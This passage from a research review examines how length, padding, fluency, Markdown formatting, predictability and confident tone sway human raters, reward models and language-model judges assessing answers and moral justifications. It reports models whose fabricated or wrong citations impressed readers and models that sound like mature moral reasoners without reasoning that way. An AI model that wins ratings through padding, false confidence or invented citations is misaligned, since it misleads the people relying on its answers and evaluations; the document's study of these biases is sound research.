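People rejected concise answers even more often than the GPT-4 judge did, so the preference for longer text isn't limited to AI judges. When the comparison answer had a similar length, all three win rates moved about halfway back to 50%. This doesn't show that half of the original advantage came from length and half from quality, because GPT-4 wrote the new comparison answers from scratch, and the longer ones probably contained more information as well as more words.

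People did not always prefer longer answers. One question asked whether a tweet was offensive, which is close to asking for a moral verdict. The GPT-4 judge chose an answer of well over 500 words, while the human vote went to a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues present this as an illustration of the judge's bias. Though only a single example, it suggests that how much detail people want depends on how much the question seems to need.

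Reward models learn from such choices. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that these models favor longer responses. Hu and colleagues got the same result with ten reward models, which all gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. They call this length bias, but asking GPT-4 for detail adds content as well as length. Reber and colleagues rewrote the same responses and got smaller estimates, which are a better guide to the effect of length alone.

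A preference for length in the training data can also make models write more. Hu and colleagues compared versions of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training lengthened the smallest version's average answer from 204 to 283 words and raised its win rate by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was only 3.2 points against opposing answers of similar length. For the largest version, the gain fell from 8.3 to 7.0 points. Matching the length therefore removed between about a sixth and a third of the improvement, although changing the opponent could have affected the result in other ways. The models are now old, but the experiments show how training on human ratings can lead a model to write the longer texts that raters later compare with people's.

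### Early tests of language-model judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a simple test of padding in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. An answer with five points now had ten, five of them repeated. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer above the original.

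Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All the judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so their failures were not just an inability to recognize equal quality. Because the longer answers contained no new points, this is much stronger evidence of a style effect than a correlation would be. However, the padding was very crude, so GPT-4's success doesn't show that it would have noticed padding by a skilled writer.

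Other evidence from that generation suggests that stronger judges still preferred longer text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers told two models to debate in arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, rose with the word limit. The researchers concluded that the judge favored longer arguments even when they were less truthful. But a debater with 300 words can make more points and answer more objections, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

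Hu and colleagues tried to explain such results by dividing the quality of a response into two parts:

- **Desirability** is the probability that a rater will accept the response to a given instruction. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length.
- **Information mass** is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the response contains that one couldn't predict from the instruction. It usually grows with length.

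For a response z to an instruction x, they assume that quality Q follows the sum of desirability D and information mass H:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

The win rate is then the share of instructions for which one model's response has a higher Q than the other's. The formula is more useful for summarizing the idea than for measurement, because the relative importance of D and H depends on the units. D is a probability and cannot exceed 1, whereas H is an entropy and has no such limit.

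To test the role of desirability, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write responses that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose (full of broad, unrelated details), while keeping the information mass about the same. All five kinds lost to GPT-4's ordinary responses, while responses written to be relevant or logical won more than half the time. The researchers also tripled the length of an ordinary response by repeating its text, which added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%.

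Hu and colleagues tested information mass by asking for concise or detailed responses. The GPT-4 judge preferred detailed responses to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones, and the responses' entropy followed the same order. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

That conclusion is plausible for GPT-4, but the experiments don't rule out an effect of apparent effort. The definitions don't account for a rater who likes length for its own sake. If such a rater accepts long responses more readily, desirability depends on length, even though it is defined as independent of length. The copying test could have revealed this preference, but a response that repeats itself three times looks like a malfunction, so a judge could reject it while still rewarding subtler padding.

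Entropy is also a poor measure of moral content. A paragraph about the weather on the day Mara broke her promise would be hard to predict from the question, so it would add entropy without adding a moral reason. Hu and colleagues could say that the paragraph lowers desirability, but then a rater would have to decide which details are relevant before desirability could be separated from information.

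### Padding and current judges

Tests from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how strongly judges still favor longer answers, mainly because they measure different things. In *Judging the Judges*, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred padded answers about 2.8 times as long as the originals, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers. The test used only 50 pairs, so Claude's preference amounts to a lead of just six pairs, compared with Llama 3.3's lead of 22 pairs for the longer answers.

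*AudioJudge* (2025) reports the same preference in models that judge recorded speech. When two spoken answers had equal ratings, every model chose the longer one more often than the shorter one. As with the official essay scores, equal ratings don't guarantee equal content, because the original raters may have liked length themselves. If they did, the longer answers would have been slightly worse in content, and the models' preference for them would be harder to justify.

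By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in 21 judge models released between April 2024 and March 2026. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, where 1 would mean that length predicted the verdict perfectly. They suggest that models have become substantially less sensitive to length over the past two generations.

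Their data are weak evidence for a decline, because the judges from 2024 also had correlations close to zero. More importantly, a low correlation doesn't show that padding has no effect on a judge's ratings. Llama 3.3 had a correlation of 0.0011 in this test but strongly preferred the padded answers in *Judging the Judges*. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a correlation of 0.0025. In ordinary pairs, answers that differ in length also differ in quality in many ways, and opposing effects can cancel out. For example, a judge that rewarded extra content and penalized padding could have a correlation of zero.

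The October 2026 experiment by Lukassen and colleagues is more informative because it compares old and new judges on the same padded texts. They used 500 math and science questions from CALM, a benchmark of biases in language-model judges. Each question came with two GPT-4-Turbo answers that reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo, instructed not to add new information, then padded one of them with redundant sentences.

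The original benchmark padded only the worse answer. This can expose a judge that rewards padding but can hardly detect one that penalizes it, because a good judge would reject the worse answer even without padding. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer. The table shows how much padding changed the share of verdicts for the padded answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
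|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, as it had in the 2023 test. Padding had little effect on GPT-4o's ratings, which fits its neutral score in *Judging the Judges*. All five judges from 2026 showed the opposite bias to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, penalizing padding when it was on the better answer.

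At least one current system still prefers padded answers. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing out a verdict. Most penalized padding or barely reacted to it, but one, Clef Flash, chose padded answers 5 to 6 percentage points more often.

It's less clear that the newer judges are wrong to penalize padding. The better answer in each pair was better only because it was clearer, and phrases such as "interestingly enough" make an explanation of simple arithmetic less clear. Padding may therefore have removed the advantage the judge was supposed to recognize. Some rewrites also changed more than length. One padded answer about the price of a pen became chatty and called the reader "dude".

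The instructions may also have influenced the results. Lukassen and colleagues told the judges to ignore length but to consider depth and level of detail. The newer judges could have overcorrected for length and might react differently without that instruction. The questions also had definite answers, so a judge could see that the extra sentences added nothing. Lukassen and colleagues warn that tone and style may matter more when there is no reference answer, for example when a judge rates whether an explanation would help a lay reader.

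### When a longer justification deserves to win

One could still argue that raters are right to prefer longer moral justifications. Moral questions usually involve several competing considerations, and a text that covers more of them gives the reader a better basis for a decision.

This objection defeats most of the evidence for length bias. It explains why longer essays score higher, why people and reward models prefer detailed answers, and why GPT-4-Turbo favored debaters who used more words. In each case, the longer texts had room for better content, which the researchers did not hold fixed.

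The padding experiments are still evidence of length bias. A rephrased list adds no considerations, so Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 had no good reason to prefer the longer answers. The same is true of the Llama and Gemini judges that favored padded answers in *Judging the Judges*, provided the padding contained no new reasons. The speech judges' preference for longer answers is also some evidence of bias, because the paired answers had equal ratings.

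These surviving results concern language-model judges, and the newest judges in the padding tests mostly show the opposite effect. A researcher who uses one of these newer judges to compare moral justifications can't assume that a model's extra words raised its score, and if those words were padding, they may have lowered it.

The objection also assumes that additional considerations make a justification better, but they don't if they are irrelevant or the author weighs them badly. When Kilov and colleagues gave models cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, the models lost their advantage in identifying the relevant ones. A long justification that mentions many facts could therefore be worse than a short one that mentions only the relevant facts.

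A fairer test would lengthen the same moral justification in three ways, adding only padding, a relevant reason, or an irrelevant reason, with all three versions the same length. If raters rated only the version with the relevant reason higher than the original, this would support the view that they reward reasoning rather than length. If they rated all three higher, length or apparent effort would be influencing them. If they rated both versions with an added reason higher, but not the padded one, they would be counting reasons without judging their relevance.

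None of the padding experiments used moral justifications or human raters. The closest evidence on human raters is the trainee teachers' preference for shorter essays, which is hard to interpret, and the comparison between Appiah and GPT-4, which came out roughly even with GPT-4 writing slightly less. The comparison shows that a model can match a respected columnist without writing more, but not how adding 200 words to either text would have affected the result.

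## Fluency, vocabulary and formatting

Two justifications of the same length can differ in fluency, or how easy they are to read. Fluency depends on grammar, word choice, organization and layout, and language models usually do well at all four. If fluency raises ratings by itself, a model's text will get higher ratings than a person's clumsier version of the same argument. But impressive vocabulary can make a text harder to read, so "better writing" doesn't always affect ratings in the same direction.

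### Why easy reading can pass for truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People don't always know where this ease comes from, and they can mistake it for a sign that a claim is true or that its author is clever. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. The color had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so the difference was purely an effect of style.

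Those readers had little else to judge by, since few people know where Osorno is. Someone rating a moral justification can at least examine its reasons, but they have no answer key, so a feeling that the text "makes sense" may still strongly affect their rating.

Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) reports three experiments in which readers judged writers less intelligent when their vocabulary was more complex. The complex vocabulary made the text harder to read, which accounted for the lower ratings. In one experiment, Oppenheimer replaced words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Such synonyms are often slightly wrong, which could lower a rating by itself, but he got the same result with two published translations of a passage by Descartes.

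He also found that a hard-to-read font made authors seem less intelligent. When the cause of the difficulty was obvious and irrelevant, readers overcorrected and became biased in the opposite direction. So people can discount fluency if they notice where it comes from, but not always by the right amount.

Polish and ornate vocabulary can therefore have opposite effects. A writer could say of Mara's broken promise that "the exigencies of her neighbor's medical predicament superseded the inconvenience occasioned to Tom". This is grammatical and sounds educated, but going by Oppenheimer's evidence, readers would probably think less of its author than if they had read the plain version. A model's text often combines clear organization with academic words, and an overall rating doesn't show whether those words raised or lowered it.

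### Spelling mistakes and meaningless essays

People who mark student work also let its language affect how they judge its content. In *Writing Neatness, Composition Errors, and Essay Grades* (1969), Marshall and Powers gave trainee teachers versions of an exam answer that differed in handwriting, spelling and grammar. They told the trainees to mark only the content, but spelling and grammar errors still affected the marks.

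For *Reliability and Validity of Rubrics for Assessment through Writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two answers to the same question. One was well written but didn't fully answer the question, while the other answered every part but contained many language errors. The markers paid more attention to the mechanics of the writing than to the content, even when they had a marking guide. Because the answers differed in both content and mechanics, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the errors as well as the 1969 one.

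Errors sometimes make an argument unclear, and a marker can't give credit for a point they can't follow. That reason doesn't justify a lower mark for a misspelled word that everyone understands.

Older essay-scoring software had the reverse problem of rewarding fluent nonsense. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and students built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator. Given up to three keywords, it writes grammatical but meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. Its essay on privacy included the sentence "Humankind will always subjugate privateness." According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, a commercial scoring program gave that essay 5.4 out of 6.

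Programs of this kind relied heavily on measurable features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and they rewarded the needlessly difficult words that Oppenheimer's readers disliked. Language-model judges are far better at distinguishing sense from nonsense, so BABEL is unlikely to fool them. Fluent text that makes sense but is wrong is harder for them to judge correctly.

### Polished answers that are false

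Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran this test on the judges of the time. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Some answers were true but contained spelling or grammar mistakes that an English learner might make. Others were fluent but contained about three major factual errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

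Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared pairs of answers. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings for answers of about 100 words.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and fluent | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| True, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| True, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Fluent, with major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

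Both models rated the fluent false answers above the true ungrammatical ones. GPT-4 rated the false answers 90 points higher, which means they would win about 63% of such comparisons. The experts rated the true answers 216 points higher, which corresponds to a win rate of about 78%, although they judged only 200 pairs in total. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the two.

Wu and Aji instructed the model judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers. The instructions didn't mention grammar. When they asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy alone, its ranking reversed, with the ungrammatical answers scoring 1018 and the false ones 794. GPT-4 had evidently detected many of the errors but gave more weight to the language in its overall verdict. This matters for moral justifications because raters often give them a single overall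 score too.

Reward models had a similar weakness a year later. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on correct and incorrect answers by GPT-4o or, for some safety questions, on safe and harmful answers. Each answer came in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer in Markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. A reward model passed a comparison if it scored the correct answer higher.

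The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. Its accuracy rose to 89.0% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the incorrect answer did.

Formatting caused only part of that drop. In two of the three kinds of comparison that make up the 46.6%, the correct answer was a short summary and the incorrect one was detailed, around ten times as long in the chat questions. Only the third kind compared detailed plain text with detailed Markdown. One model in the top 20, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite tendency. It was right 69.4% of the time when the incorrect answer was more elaborate and 57.5% of the time when the correct answer was.

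Style seems to have mattered most where Skywork was least accurate at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its average accuracy on safety questions was 95.7%, which leaves little room for any style effect. In math, where its average was 60.6%, accuracy fell to 28.4% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. If this pattern holds more generally, ratings of moral justifications are at risk of being swayed by style, because the difference between a good justification and a mediocre one is often subtle.

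### Bullet points and bold type

*Judging the Judges* tested formatting more cleanly, in experiments run between April and June 2025. Each of its 50 pairs of answers had the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred Markdown, and −1 means it always preferred prose.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 +0.40. GPT-4o was the least affected, at +0.10. Formatting had a larger effect than padding for every judge except Llama 3.3. Telling the judges to analyze the answers step by step before deciding lowered the score a little, to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude.

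Markdown can make an answer easier to use, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. For comparison, two people chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it in 73–97% of cases. This is weak evidence about human taste, since one of the two people was the article's author and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, it suggests that most of the judges prefer Markdown much more strongly than people do.

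The preference for Markdown also varied widely by subject. Averaged over the five judges, it was +0.76 for factual questions and +0.71 for math, but only +0.06 for creative writing. None of the questions was about ethics. A judge rating an argument about whether to break a promise might prefer a numbered list of considerations for and against, as it might for a factual question, or it might treat the argument as an essay and prefer paragraphs.

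In Terwiesch and Meincke's blind comparisons, GPT-4 copied the paragraphing of Appiah's column, so formatting can't have given it much of an advantage. Formatting could matter more when a researcher puts a chatbot's raw answer next to a paragraph written by a person.

### A judge's taste for predictable text

Language-model judges may also respond to something similar to processing fluency. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. A text's perplexity summarizes how badly the model predicts it:

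perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Familiar phrasing has lower perplexity than unusual phrasing.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the open models they tested favored the answer with lower perplexity (text that is more predictable to the model), and several did so more strongly than the human voters. The pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. They concluded that models may favor their own answers mainly because the text is familiar to them.

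Comparing the models with people was important because predictable answers might be better. But the researchers didn't rewrite any answers to make them more or less predictable, so another property of predictable answers could explain the judges' choices.

An experiment from September 2026 supports part of this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models evaluated answers from all four. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than the other judges did. Those answers were also much easier for the judge to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families.

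After Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this predictability, their estimate of the family preference fell by 61%. They describe this as an association and don't claim that predictability caused the preference. Their measure of general similarity in style and meaning had no detectable effect, but it wasn't designed to pick up features such as lists or hedges.

Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that predictability isn't the whole explanation:

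- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' treatment of their own and other models' outputs among the quarter of texts they found most predictable. The self-preference ratio, which would be 1 without any favoritism, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a health benchmark.
- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

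A model judge might favor another model's moral justifications because their balanced, familiar phrasing is easier to predict than a person's more idiosyncratic writing. None of these experiments tested that. It also wouldn't explain why human raters prefer model texts, unless familiar phrasing makes a text easier for people to read too.

### The vocabulary of moral theory

In moral justifications, words such as "autonomy", "dignity" and "obligation" could themselves affect ratings. Dillion and colleagues found more moral words in GPT-4o's advice than in Appiah's. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farre (2024) analysed an experiment with 1,251 participants and found that the models' arguments were about as persuasive as people's but used more moral language and more complex words and grammar. Oppenheimer's results might suggest that difficult language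 would put the models at a disadvantage, but stronger arguments or more moral language could have made up for it.

Kasat and colleagues address the question more directly. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's 1969 theory of moral development, which *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) summarizes. The theory has six stages in three levels: pre-conventional (Stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and post-conventional (5 and 6). A person's stage depends on the kind of reason they give. The table illustrates this with invented defenses of Mara's decision and shows how Kasat and colleagues classified the models' answers.

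| Stage | Main concern | Defense of Mara | Models' answers | Typical adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Her neighbor would have been furious if she had refused. | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | Her neighbor will owe her a favor. | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good neighbor helps in an emergency. | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | A community can't function unless emergencies come first. | 10% | about 50% |
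| 5 | Social contract and rights | Everyone could accept a practice of promising that allows for emergencies. | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | Concern for human life comes before convenience, whoever is involved. | 31% | about 5% |

Thirteen models gave more than 600 answers to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a broken promise. Model judges placed 86% of the answers in Stages 5 and 6, though only about a fifth of adults reason at those stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way.

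Kasat and colleagues infer that the models use the same register whatever the problem, partly because the scores varied so little. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. But a stage is a coarse label, and two Stage 5 answers can rely on completely different rights. Someone with firm principles would also reach the same stage on every dilemma.

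Their other main evidence is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions that seemed to fit Stage 3 or 4. In Kohlberg's theory, though, people at any stage can support either side of a dilemma, as the six defenses of Mara show for one side, so these mismatches are not necessarily inconsistencies. They are harder to interpret than a text whose reasons support the opposite of its verdict.

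The evidence about language comes closest to showing a style effect. Models received higher stage ratings when their responses had greater semantic density (r = 0.61) and more complex syntax (r = 0.55), while coherence didn't independently predict the stage. The judge may have rewarded sophisticated prose, but these correlations could also appear if it ignored style, because abstract principles take more abstract language to express than fear of an angry neighbor does.

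The results for one model count against the idea that moral vocabulary alone raises the score. Qwen3-30B Coder, which was trained for programming, used noticeably fewer moral terms than the general-purpose models. Kasat and colleagues write that it also scored lower, but its average in their table is 5.33, above GPT-4o's 5.22 and level with DeepSeek R1's.

The judges are a further problem. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 gave similar average stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but they may still have disagreed about individual answers. All three were also trained on human preferences and may share a bias toward answers that mention rights and principles. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the classifications against human ones. The researchers also took the percentages for adults from earlier research and didn't have the same judges classify human answers. If the judges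 place almost any articulate answer in Stage 5, much of the gap between models and people could come from the scoring.

Rewording the answers would be a better test. A researcher could take a Stage 4 defense of Mara and replace "Tom was counting on her" with "Tom had a legitimate expectation of her assistance", without changing any of the reasons. If judges then rated the text Stage 5, the new vocabulary would have raised the score. If they still rated it Stage 4, the high-stage ratings would be better evidence about the models' reasons.

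### Why readers preferred the models' explanations

Readers' own accounts give some idea of which features they notice. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 US adults pairs of articles explaining why a claim about COVID-19 was false. One article in each pair was by a professional fact-checker and the other was by GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. The researchers chose pairs of similar length (the human articles averaged 351 words and the models' 334) and didn't mention AI until the end.

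In 495 comparisons, readers preferred the model's article about 62% of the time for clarity, for completeness and for persuasiveness. They gave five main kinds of reason:

- The articles got to the point and left out unnecessary details.
- They seemed objective.
- They looked professional and referred to reputable sources.
- They used everyday language.
- They stayed calm, while some of the human articles sounded angry or accusatory.

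Some of these reasons concern content. Leaving out irrelevant details takes judgment, and a reputable source is better evidence than a social media post. But a reference can also impress readers without supporting the claim. Zhou and colleagues note that the models' citations made a good impression even when they were wrong or nonexistent, and the experiment didn't measure the articles' accuracy.

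The praise for everyday language is surprising, because two standard readability formulas rated the models' articles as harder to read than the human ones. These formulas use the length of words and sentences, so they don't measure whether an article begins with its main point and stays on it. Good organization may have made up for the longer words. The researchers also applied the formulas to the full collection of articles, and the shorter human articles used in the reading experiment may have differed from the rest.

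Readers may want something different from a moral justification than from an article about a false medical claim. The article can state the facts and stay neutral, but a moral justification has to take a side, so a calm, impersonal tone could seem evasive. In the Confederate site and beach dilemmas, Appiah's clear directions seem to have worked better than GPT-4's smoother but more abstract advice.

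## Hedges, caveats and confident tone

People attribute the high ratings of models' moral texts either to readers liking careful, balanced writing or to readers liking a confident tone. These explanations seem to contradict each other. In the experiment by Howe and colleagues, participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced than the columnists', which fits the first explanation. The second fits a long line of research on trust in confident speakers.

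Both accounts can be true of the same text, because writing can be both careful and confident. Each label covers more than one feature, and some features change the content more than others.

### Doubt, exceptions, assurance and authority

The table separates four features that readers and researchers often run together, using Mara's broken promise again.

| Feature | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
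| Hedge | "It was probably permissible for Mara to break her promise." | Lowers the stated certainty |
| Confident wording | "It was unquestionably permissible." | Raises the stated certainty |
| Caveat | "It would have been wrong if Tom had stood to lose his apartment." | Adds a consideration |
| Sign of authority | "As the philosopher W. D. Ross argued, preventing harm can outweigh a promise." | Adds a source that seems to support the reasons |

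Hedges and confident wording move the same thing, stated certainty, in opposite directions. A caveat can leave the certainty where it was, so a text can contain several caveats and no hedges at all:

> Mara was clearly right to break her promise to Tom, because her neighbor had to get to the hospital and nobody else could drive. She would have been wrong if Tom had stood to lose his apartment, or if her neighbor could have waited until the evening, and she certainly owes Tom her next free Saturday.

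This version includes two exceptions and a remaining duty but never sounds unsure, so a rater could fairly call it both balanced and confident. By contrast, "I suppose it was probably all right, more or less" expresses a lot of doubt but doesn't include any fact that would change the verdict.

Caveats and confident wording can both raise ratings without contradiction if caveats do so by covering more considerations and confident wording does so through tone. The effect of caveats would then be mostly one of content, and some marking criteria reward such coverage directly. Only the effect of confident wording would be one of style, and whether it is depends on whether the confidence is justified.

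Citing an authority such as Ross gives the reader some evidence for a moral claim if Ross did argue for it and had good reasons. A made-up citation only appears to give evidence, but a rater who doesn't check it will give it the same credit as a real one.

### Confident people and hedged arguments

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer an adviser who gave extreme probabilities to one who gave moderate ones, and to think him more knowledgeable, even though he was overconfident. The heuristic has some basis, since people who know more often do sound surer, but it fails when someone sounds surer without knowing more.

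Listeners can correct for a speaker's confidence once they catch the speaker in a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people judge witness testimony. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. But when a detail turned out to be wrong, witnesses who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had been unsure, and could end up less credible. People seemed to be judging calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

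This correction is rarely available for moral justifications. Nobody can later produce a document proving that Mara should have kept her promise, so a writer who calls her choice "unquestionably permissible" runs little risk of being proved wrong. A rater might still catch a false fact or a contradiction, but the writer may never be penalized for being too certain of the verdict.

*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) is the best-known demonstration that a speaker can seem authoritative without saying much of substance, but the evidence is much weaker than its reputation. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behavior, and had him give a lively lecture full of contradictions and invented words. His audiences, mostly educators and mental health professionals, rated it favorably. The study had no comparison lecture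 with good content, a dull delivery or an ordinary introduction, so it can't show whether the credentials, the jokes or the confident manner led to the ratings. The audiences also weren't specialists in the subject, so they may have assumed that the parts they couldn't follow made sense to experts.

Written hedges have a smaller effect, and it varies. In *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, Durik, Britt and colleagues (2008) changed where hedges appeared in an argument and whether they were colloquial or professional in tone. Hedges lowered readers' opinions of the argument and its author when they were colloquial and attached to statements of data, but not otherwise. A plausible explanation is that a writer who is unsure of the data gives readers less to rely on, while one who interprets solid data cautiously may seem competent.

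For moral texts, this suggests that "her neighbor may have needed a ride, I guess" would lower a writer's ratings more than "on balance, this seems permissible". Counting all the hedges in a text would not show this difference.

### Factual errors in assertive answers

Most chatbot research on the effect of confidence has used factual tasks, where someone can check the answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models to summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked each response for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which each group marked a factual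 error, excluding refusals.

| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more. The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for the cautious responses, but less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for the authoritative ones.

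The gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' error rates is better evidence than either group's rates alone. The researchers checked about 60 responses for each tone, so each of their percentages has a standard error of around five points, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could partly be chance. They also knew what they were looking for. But if nearly a quarter of the authoritative responses contained an error, chance would hardly explain why crowdworkers marked errors in only 2.2% of them.

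The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone, so this test can't isolate the effect of tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. One user who asked how to make sloe gin got a disclaimer of limited knowledge from a cautious model, followed by instructions for ordinary gin. Raters would probably score that response lower for its content, regardless of its tone.

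Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between the responses' ratings for assertiveness and quality. They acknowledge that the causation could run either way. The figure is even harder to interpret because the assertiveness question asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. A good response is usually more persuasive than a bad one, so some correlation would have appeared even if tone had no effect on the quality ratings.

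Moral justifications include factual claims too, and a confident tone might hide errors in them. It might also make a rater less likely to notice that an argument leaves out an objection, but this experiment did not measure that.

### What preference data reward

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the data used to train reward models favors confident text, as one would expect if people like it. In four open preference datasets, expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%). Expressions of uncertainty were also less common in the chosen texts (4.47%, against 5.02% in the rejected ones).

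In direct comparisons, annotators preferred plain text to confident text by about 9%, and preferred both to hedged text by a similar margin. These differences are small, and the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, because answers that express uncertainty are often wrong.

A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that the plain one is preferred more than 99% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the penalty for hedging in a full response, because the openings contained no answer. Even so, the result shows that a mild tendency in human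 choices can become a strong one in a model trained on them.

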